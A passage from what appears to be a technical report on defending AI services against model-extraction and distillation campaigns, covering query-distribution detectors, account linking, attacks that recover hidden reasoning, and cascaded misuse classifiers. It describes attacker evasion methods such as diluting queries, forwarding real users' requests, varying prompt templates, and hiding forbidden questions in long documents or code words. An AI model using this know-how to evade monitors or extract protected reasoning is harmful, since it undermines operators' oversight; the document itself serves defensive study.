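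| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD did best at every mixture except 5%, where the Mahalanobis distance flagged more windows. But the Mahalanobis distance also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows, and a threshold strict enough to reduce that to 0.3% would have made it miss some attacks it detected. A fairer comparison would have set every method to the same false positive rate.

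The detection rate at 5% averaged 59.0% but varied widely between pairs. MMD detected every such window for two of the pairs and only 4% for two others. The template was easy to detect because it made all the attack queries resemble each other. Wikipedia text was hard to distinguish when the harmless users were asking reading-comprehension questions of the kind people write about encyclopedia articles. Operators should expect results near the bottom of the range if their customers use the model for much the same purposes as an attacker would.

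Detection falls steeply as the hostile share shrinks because MMD² is a squared distance. If a share ρ of the window is hostile, the window's average position moves only a fraction ρ of the way from harmless traffic towards the attack, so MMD² scales with ρ². At 5%, the signal is 1/400 of what a fully hostile window would give. Random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries in the window, so if the hostile share halves, the detector needs about four times as many queries to do equally well.

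Small windows performed badly. On five of the pairs, when 5% of the queries in a window were hostile, MMD detected 74.4% of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2% of 100-query windows, which each contained five hostile queries. Larger windows take longer to fill, though. If an operator makes a separate window for each account, a customer who sends 100 queries a day will take 15 days to fill a 1,500-query window.

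The detector also depends on clean reference data, which an operator cannot guarantee if someone was already copying the model when the data was collected. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference pool. When attack queries made up 1% of the pool, detection of windows with 5% hostile queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%, though the false positive rate stayed at 1.1%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and only 0.3% of those that were 5% hostile, because the hostile windows now matched the reference mixture and the harmless ones deviated from it.

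Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose their queries to reduce the MMD score, using one extraction method on a model that classifies film reviews. When 5% of the queries in a window were hostile, the detection rate fell from 84.0% to 70.0% in one version and 78.0% in another, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. Windows with at least 10% hostile queries still set off an alarm every time. The test covered only one task, and Liu and colleagues expect that stronger attackers could do better.

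Scoring each query separately would avoid the problem of dilution. *FlowGuard* (2026) proposes this for models that detect intrusions in energy systems. It learns what normal inputs look like and scores each new one by how probable it is, regardless of which account sent it. The approach is aimed at attackers who have no data of their own and must send artificial inputs. Individual queries to a language model reveal much less. Liu and colleagues found that a single attack query in text scored as more unusual than a harmless one 70.1% of the time with the Mahalanobis distance, and 49.5% of the time with DATE, which is no better than chance.

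### A day of traffic

An operator that handles 10 million queries a day has about 6,667 windows of 1,500 queries. Suppose 5% of the queries in 10 of those windows are hostile. At the rates in the table, MMD flags about 6 of the 10 and about 20 (0.3%) of the 6,657 harmless windows, so roughly one alarm in four is real. The Mahalanobis distance flags about 7 of the 10 but also raises about 945 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 130 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, an analyst needs a little over four hours to review the day's alarms with MMD and about 20 working days with the Mahalanobis distance.

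A correct alarm flags a window containing 75 hostile queries and 1,425 benign ones, and the analyst still has to identify the hostile ones.

The example also assumes that the hostile queries arrive close together. An attacker who spread 100,000 queries evenly over that day's traffic would contribute only 1% of each window, a smaller share than any that Liu and colleagues tested. By the earlier reasoning, detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share would require windows about 25 times as large, or about 37,500 queries. Putting the attacker's queries in one window would work much better, but the operator would have to know which accounts belong together, and real campaigns use many accounts to prevent this.

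### Results on real chat traffic

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October preprint, independent researcher Khilar (2026) tested MMD under conditions closer to a real service. Khilar took the harmless traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept it in its original weekly order. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with no account busier than a typical user.

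MMD did considerably worse. Khilar used earlier weeks to set MMD's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. MMD detected 60% of campaigns that sent maths problems, 32% of those that sent programming tasks and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. At a false positive rate of 11.6%, the operator in the example above would face about 770 false alarms a day instead of 20.

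The questions people ask a chatbot change from week to week, and many ordinary users can change theirs at the same time, for instance when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Liu and colleagues could not observe these changes because they drew the reference batches and the harmless test windows at random from the same dataset. Their 0.3% therefore measures only how often two samples of unchanging traffic differ by chance.

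Changes that users share also affect how much testing an operator needs. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent trials, its actual false positive rate is probably below about 3/n. Khilar points out that windows from the same week are not independent, since they share the same news and deadlines. If 960 windows without a false alarm come from only 24 weeks, the operator can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 12%, rather than the roughly 0.3% that 960 independent windows would support.

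Khilar also built a detector that looks for accounts whose topics depart from the previous month's traffic in the same direction. After fixing every setting, Khilar ran it once on 17 later weeks. It detected all the maths campaigns and 57% of the campaigns in which half the queries were ordinary text, with a false positive rate of 1.9% against a target of 1%. These results are better than MMD's, but hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. When they made up 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors combined a usable false positive rate with good detection. A large provider would probably face far smaller shares.

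Contaminated reference data also weakened the new detector. Its success against maths campaigns fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign was already under way and growing during the weeks used to set the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of old reference data alongside the regularly updated one, so that the operator can see whether the threshold is drifting.

Khilar's detector also raised an alarm every time ten harmless accounts worked through a maths benchmark together.

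Khilar's results partly agree with Liu and colleagues' on how much an attacker loses by evading detection. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers from each campaign. When the student lacked the maths skill being taught, the campaigns that escaped every detector gave it at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. But a student that could already do the maths, and only had to learn how to set out its answers, gained just as much from campaigns designed to look natural.

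### Limits on any test of the queries

Some of these failures would remain even with a perfect statistical test. Khilar gives a simple bound on the share of campaigns a test can detect. Suppose a harmless group whose queries follow exactly the same distribution as a campaign's appears in a share g of weeks, and the operator tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Any test of the queries must flag the harmless group as often as it flags the campaign, so it can detect at most a share α/g of campaigns. If such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1%, the test will detect at most 10% of campaigns. The bound matters most when an attacker runs its own service and forwards its customers' genuine questions to the model.

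An extraction campaign can evade detection without matching harmless traffic exactly, because the operator can only run tests that finish in a reasonable time. Karchmer (2022) uses this fact to argue that "observational" defences, which decide whether a client is hostile by statistical analysis of its queries, cannot guarantee security. An operator would want such a defence to be, in Karchmer's terms, both complete (it lets harmless clients use the model freely) and sound (it catches hostile clients before they can reverse-engineer the model).

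The attack comes from earlier work on covert learning. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) looked for ways to learn an unknown function by querying it while an untrusted intermediary watches, with the queries chosen so that the intermediary learns nothing about the function or the learner's goal. In model extraction, the intermediary is the operator's detector.

The disguise relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone with a secret string of bits generates many random strings. For each one, they count the positions where both strings have a 1 and record whether the count is odd or even, but occasionally record the wrong answer. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can recover the secret from these records, or even distinguish them from random bits. A covert learner uses this to construct queries that look random to everyone else, while keeping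 a secret that lets it extract what it needs from the answers.

A complete defence has to accept a harmless client's random-looking queries. If an efficient defence accepted these but rejected the covert learner's queries, it could be used to tell the two apart efficiently, which the assumption rules out. An efficient, complete defence must therefore accept both and let the covert learner copy the model, so it cannot also be sound unless learning parity with noise is easier than cryptographers think.

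The theorem requires a strong version of the hardness assumption, under which even some very slow programs fail. It deals with models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, and language models are far more complicated. The covert-learning methods behind it assume that the features of a harmless input vary independently of each other. Words in a sentence depend on each other, so a string of independently chosen words would look very odd in a chatbot's log.

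Detectors such as MMD can still be useful. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attacker, but real attackers may send recognisable sets of maths problems, which a statistical test can catch. The theorem also means that good results against known attacks give no assurance about an attacker who has studied the detector.

The argument also does not apply to defences that do more than observe, such as altering some of the model's answers. For models that answer yes or no, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) reports that randomly changing some answers increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor, because the attacker can repeat a question and take the most common answer. A server could prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same question, but its honest customers would get the wrong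 answer too.

An operator can also look beyond the queries, since covert queries do nothing to hide a client's payment details.

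## Linking the accounts behind an extraction campaign

An attacker who opens enough accounts can make each one look like an ordinary customer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could produce in a few weeks. It is less than half of the 1,500 queries that Liu and colleagues' detector needed to work well, so an operator that ran the detector on each account separately would never collect enough queries from most of them.

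The number of exchanges per account varied around this average. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which it says used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign with far less traffic per account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. That is an average of at most four requests each, too few to test how an account's queries are distributed. Pooled, the requests would fill ten windows of 1,500 with only hostile queries. Liu and colleagues' detector flagged every such window in its tests, but it is difficult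 to find out which accounts to pool.

### Joining accounts into a graph

Operators can treat the problem as a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point is an account, and a line joins two accounts that have something in common. Anthropic names several features that helped it connect accounts or trace them to a company:

- **Payment methods.** One card may pay for many accounts.
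- **Network addresses.** Many accounts may connect from one address, though this is weak evidence alone.
- **Timing.** Accounts may start and stop together, or take turns so that none exceeds its limit. An operator can divide the week into short slots and look for accounts whose busy slots coincide or alternate too neatly.
- **Request metadata.** A program sends technical details along with each prompt, such as its own name and version, and unusual combinations can recur across accounts.
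- **Prompt templates.** Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Hashing prompts finds only exact copies of a template. To find variations, an operator can split each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measure the share of runs that two prompts have in common.

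A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare. The operator can instead list the accounts that use each card, address or template, and compare only accounts on the same list.

Anthropic does not explain how it weighs these features. One established approach comes from record linkage, in which statisticians decide whether two database entries describe the same person. For each feature, let m be the probability that two accounts in the same campaign share it, and u the probability that two unrelated accounts do. If the features are independent, then

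odds of a link = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Suppose that one campaign controls 1,000 of an operator's million accounts. The prior odds that two accounts picked at random both belong to it are about one to a million. The figures in this example are invented.

| Shared feature | Same campaign (m) | Unrelated accounts (u) | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
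| Network address | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompt template | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 |
| Coordinated timing | 50% | 1 in 50 | 25 |

If the operator has compared only the cards and they match, the odds that two accounts are linked are 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%. If their templates also match, the odds rise to 160 to 1, or 99.4%. For two accounts that pay separately but share an address, a template and their timing, the odds are about 20 to 1 before the operator allows for the different cards, which lower them slightly. If only the template and timing match, the probability is just 2%.

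The calculation overstates the evidence when features tend to occur together. Employees of one company may share a card, an office network, working hours and a template that a colleague wrote. Multiplying counts these as four separate coincidences, although they have a single innocent cause. The value of u also depends on the particular card or address. An address shared by 5,000 customers of a privacy service is much weaker evidence than one that only two accounts have ever used.

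The operator then keeps the lines whose odds exceed a threshold. Accounts connected by those lines, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster. Accounts A and C may have nothing in common, but if A shares a card and a template with B, and B shares an address, a different template and its timing with C, all three join the same cluster. This helps against an attacker who varies the details, but it also spreads mistakes. A reseller that pays for 300 unrelated customers with one card can cause them all to be merged. Community-detection algorithms reduce the damage by splitting a cluster where only a few lines connect two dense groups.

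### Deciding whether a cluster is hostile

A cluster of accounts may belong to a company, a university course, a reseller or an extraction campaign. The signs of extraction Anthropic looks for are a large volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training a model. It has not published a formula for combining these signs. An operator could add up measures of them for each cluster, or apply a query-distribution test from the previous section to the cluster's pooled traffic.

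The score should not count the same evidence twice. If the operator used prompt templates to build the clusters, every cluster, including the harmless ones, will contain repetitive prompts. Sign-up dates, payment failures and the range of subjects would then be better evidence of intent than repetition.

Attackers can also dilute a cluster of accounts with unrelated traffic. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access to models in countries where the developer does not offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Even if an operator links all of these accounts correctly, the campaign might make up only a small share of their pooled queries. This dilution makes query-distribution tests much less reliable.

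OpenAI's July case shows the value and limits of searching by template. After finding the 4,000 users, OpenAI looked for related prompt patterns and reached a cluster of more than 15,000, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of it to individuals associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators it saw came from a single actor. A method can spread through a forum or a reseller to people who don't know each other. Some of them may not be attackers, since independent security researchers were testing a related weakness in early July, the month of the campaign.

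### The campaigns that companies and agencies reported

Just Security, an online publication on law and security policy, reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo on 12 February 2026 saying DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences.

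Anthropic published its account of the three campaigns eleven days later. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, whose accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Some prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores a developer needs for reinforcement learning, or training that rewards good outputs. Others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers there, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

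MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch. A simultaneous switch by thousands of supposedly separate customers is further evidence that one party controls them, although an ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model.

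In April, a White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Three US agencies set out more detail on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and recommended that American companies monitor three aspects of usage:

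- **Subscription-to-usage ratios.** The agencies say that the Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. An operator could look for, say, a $200 subscription whose monthly use would cost $5,000 at API prices.
- **Immediate maximum use by new accounts.** New customers usually take some time to find uses for a model, whereas an account that someone opened for a campaign may reach its limit on the first day.
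- **Enterprise-scale throughput.** An account that a customer registered as personal may send as much traffic as a large company.

Two days later, Anthropic published new cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that the distillation cases involved at least seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign against it so far to operators linked to Alibaba. That campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The table compares three of these cases with the one at OpenAI.

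| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction pattern at OpenAI | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | under 2 |
| Moonshot at Anthropic | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) at Anthropic | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Alibaba at Anthropic | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | busiest day | about 860 |

The agencies' usage signals could plausibly have caught the accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba and Zhipu, but would have been of little use against an account that sent six requests a day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* points out that large, legitimate corporate workloads can produce some of the same signals, so an operator also needs evidence about identities and infrastructure.

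The accounts in the Alibaba campaign were also easy to link, because they all used one fixed prompt to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this prompt allowed Anthropic to treat more than 3,500 accounts as a single effort. A hash of the prompt would have been enough to find every account that sent it, but an attacker who reads about this can vary the wording.

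Moonshot's traffic was much harder to recognise by content. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with requests that reached it through certain programming tools, and Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These requests came from real users, and Khilar's bound implies that a test of the queries has little power in that case. Anthropic could still look for links between the accounts, since most of the 5,380 that forwarded Moonshot's requests were in Singapore and Japan.

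### Protecting the model's reasoning

Several of these campaigns sought protected reasoning, the hidden intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer. These steps can contain information that the answer omits, which makes them useful for training another model. Some providers avoid storing the reasoning by encrypting it and sending it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so the model can continue.

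The attackers got models to reproduce the hidden text in readable form without breaking the encryption, in some cases by reusing encrypted reasoning outside the conversation it came from. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such attempts. Outside researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer make their attack work after notifying the companies. OpenAI said that the attempts in July were not necessarily successful and, according to Tom's Hardware, did not publish a success rate.

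OpenAI described its newer defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. It trains its models to refuse requests to reveal their reasoning, and classifiers check the requests and the outputs. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released three days earlier, also tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection cannot read the new models' reasoning.

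OpenAI tested the defences with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) gives results from six attacking models. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

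These are large reductions, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the tests, so the results do not show how much each defence contributed. If each attempt were a single request, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,640 times at the old rate of 54.0% and 32 times at the new rate of 0.2%. Repeated failures would also give the operator more evidence for linking accounts. However, the tests were internal, and human attackers may find methods that the six models did not.

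OpenAI also studied how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's hidden reasoning. It fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained student on the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It trained one copy on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a user would normally see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. OpenAI then compared the students' cybersecurity abilities.

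After fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the one trained on summaries. OpenAI then trained both further, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, the student trained on the exact reasoning did better only when both could use the largest amount of computation in the test. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better.

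OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The study supports this mainly for attackers who can afford to run the copy at its most expensive setting, which the hardest attacks may well need. It gives little reason to think that hiding the reasoning prevents distillation in general, because the student trained on only the visible material did better at the cheaper settings.

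### Bans, identity checks and altered answers

Bans are the most common response. OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts connected with unauthorised distillation each week this year. But Anthropic reports that proxy services replace banned accounts with new ones. A ban also comes too late to stop an account that needed to send only four requests. In its July case, OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July, three days after the burst of 16,000 requests ended.

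OpenAI tries to ban an entire network once it has confirmed a violation. This sets the attacker back more than losing accounts one at a time, and leaves them less chance to work out which signal exposed one account and change it on the others. However, the operator has to let the campaign continue while it investigates, and an error in the graph can cut off hundreds of honest customers at once.

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks cannot stop someone using a key stolen from a customer who has already passed them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, mentions stolen keys and credit cards among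 the attackers' methods. The checks also put off legitimate users. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Attackers may not notice slightly worse answers, whereas they would know from a ban that the operator had detected them. But the agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. The companies could, for example, send the same question through two unrelated accounts and compare the answers.

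Altered answers also harm honest customers whom the operator suspects by mistake. At the rates in the first section's example, about eleven of every twelve windows with altered answers would belong to honest users. A customer who receives a subtly wrong calculation may never learn why, whereas one who loses access can appeal. With the forwarding that Anthropic describes, altered answers would also harm Kimi's users, who might not know that any of their questions went to Claude. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that do not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but has not published measurements of their effect. Until such measurements exist, the case for altering answers is strongest for clusters the operator has already investigated.

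Sharing information helps with campaigns that spread across several companies. Someone who sends ten requests a day to each of five providers looks like a light user to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its February brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. OpenAI gave the Forum its findings on the July campaign, and Anthropic says that reports from other companies helped it attribute some of its own cases. Companies could exchange network addresses and hashes of fixed prompts without exchanging conversations, but a customer whom one provider wrongly suspects could then lose access to several.

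None of these measures can stop an attacker from buying logs of honest customers' past conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have done this. The accounts are real, their owners asked genuine questions, and the buyer never contacts the provider, so the graph contains nothing suspicious. Hiding the model's reasoning makes the logs less valuable, but they still contain the visible answers, and OpenAI's student models learned a good deal from those.

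RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise its cost or lower the quality of the copies, and that governments may need broader policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised technical solutions more in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The reported campaigns fit RAND's view better. OpenAI's enforcement increased markedly over the summer, which suggests earlier bans had not made distillation unattractive, although better detection could also explain part of the increase.

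### Disputes over who did what

An operator that accuses a company of distillation has to do more than link the accounts. It also has to show that the company controlled them and trained a model on the answers they received. Payment records and metadata can help show control. Proving the training usually depends on what happened inside the accused company, which the operator cannot see.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and China's government has rejected the American claims. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national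 security.

The accusers also stand to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development. Meta also has commercial interests. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

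Some details make these accusations more credible despite the companies' commercial motive. OpenAI weakened its own case by acknowledging that its July attackers may have failed and that it could not connect them all to one actor. OpenAI and Anthropic separately reported similar attacks on protected reasoning that summer, and the outside researchers confirmed the underlying weakness. But the companies share information, so their conclusions are not fully independent. They have also published little of the raw evidence, so outsiders cannot check how unusual the metadata was or how many harmless accounts had the same features.

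The same outside researchers also looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves, as a later section describes. They found that Kimi K3 sometimes produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation". A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude.

The agencies' advisory contains dates that cannot all be right. It says that DeepSeek distilled data from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025, and even Claude 3.7, the oldest Anthropic model on the list, came out in February 2025, a month after R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 later that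 year, so the agencies may have combined evidence about several versions under two names and given too early an end date. Even if they did, the list is not reliable evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download and use, so learning from that model is not comparable to evading a ban on access to Claude. The advisory also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the case Infobae describes is a failed attempt by Zhipu. Anthropic published only a selection of its cases, so the two accounts may be compatible, but its report does not clearly corroborate the agencies' claim.

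The agencies' most far-reaching claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement. They infer this from the scale of the campaigns. The number of requests shows how much data a company collected, but not how much of it the company used or how good its model would have been without it. Moonshot or DeepSeek could answer that by opening its training records to an independent auditor. The American companies could let the same auditor examine their logs. If they had deposited hashes of those logs with an outsider during the campaigns, the auditor could also confirm that nobody had altered the logs since.

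## Detecting misuse by users and agents

Copying a model takes thousands of answers, but someone who wants instructions for making a weapon may need only a few. An operator therefore has to assess each exchange (a prompt and the model's answer) while the model is still writing, rather than wait for 1,500 queries to accumulate. Because nearly all exchanges are harmless, the check also has to use little compute, so operators tend to build it in stages.

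### How a staged monitor works

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot why people shouldn't mix two common cleaning products. A small classifier scores the exchange, and because the subject is toxic gas, the score exceeds a low threshold. A larger, slower classifier then scores the exchange again. The answer is ordinary safety advice, so the second score is low and the teacher notices nothing. If the second score had been high, the system would have cut off the answer.

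The operator can then check the account's history. One stopped answer in two years is probably a mistake, but forty in an afternoon suggest that someone is testing ways around the safeguards. An analyst reads only the worst cases and decides whether to ban the account, because there are too many alarms to review them all this way. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and stops 0.05% of them produces 5,000 cases a day, which would take more than 800 hours to read at ten minutes each.

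If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share p of exchanges, the average cost is

cost per exchange = c₁ + p·c₂

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a cascade at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the small classifier's compute per exchange, c₁, is 1, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 3 for running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the 1.3, so replacing it with something that uses less compute saves the most.

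Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies the activations at token t, written aₜ, by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

zₜ = w·aₜ + b

A high probe score zₜ indicates harmful content. The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations.

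Training a probe is awkward because each exchange has a single label, and a harmful exchange can begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score z over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word could not raise an alarm. They also weighted each position in proportion to e raised to the power of that average, which concentrates the training on the highest-scoring passages.

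In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get forbidden information about weapons, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. This was nearly as few as with the large classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Only an operator that holds the weights can use the probe, because a company that uses someone else's API never receives the activations.

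Replacing the small classifier with a probe brings c₁ close to zero. Anthropic's final design sent 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the average compute was about 0.055 × 3 = 0.17. This is consistent with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

### Why the error rates do not simply multiply

In a simple cascade, an exchange has to set off both classifiers before the system stops it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the small classifier's true and false positive rates, and T₂ and F₂ the large one's. If the two err independently, the combined rates are

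T = T₁ × T₂ and F = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the small classifier flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless exchanges, and the large one flags 90% and 1%. If they flag exchanges independently, both would flag 85.5% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 is an attack and the system stops an answer only when both classifiers flag the exchange, 63% of the stopped answers would be attacks, compared with 8.3% for the large classifier alone.

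In practice, the small and large classifiers make many of the same mistakes, because they process the same text and were trained on similar examples. A harmless question about toxic gas tends to score high on both. If the large classifier flags 5% of the harmless exchanges that reach it instead of 1%, the combined false positive rate rises to 0.25%, and only about a quarter of the stopped answers are attacks. The overlap helps detection slightly, since the attacks that reach the large classifier tend to be the obvious ones, but attacks that the small classifier misses never reach the large one.

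Cunningham and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the two classifiers' errors overlap. Their small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the large one, which they had set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats when used alone. If the errors were independent, the cascade would refuse about 0.01% of traffic, but it refused 0.036% of production traffic. The comparison is imprecise because the traffic differed and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

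Two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's, so combining the probe with a classifier adds more information than combining two classifiers. For exchanges that reach the large classifier, Anthropic's final design uses a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

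Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The system needed about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use.

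Attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers by scattering a forbidden question through a long document, or by telling the model to answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. The 2026 system checks the answer together with the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

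The table compares a rebuilt version of the 2025 design with three newer ones. Testers looked for attacks that worked on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight such questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
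|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
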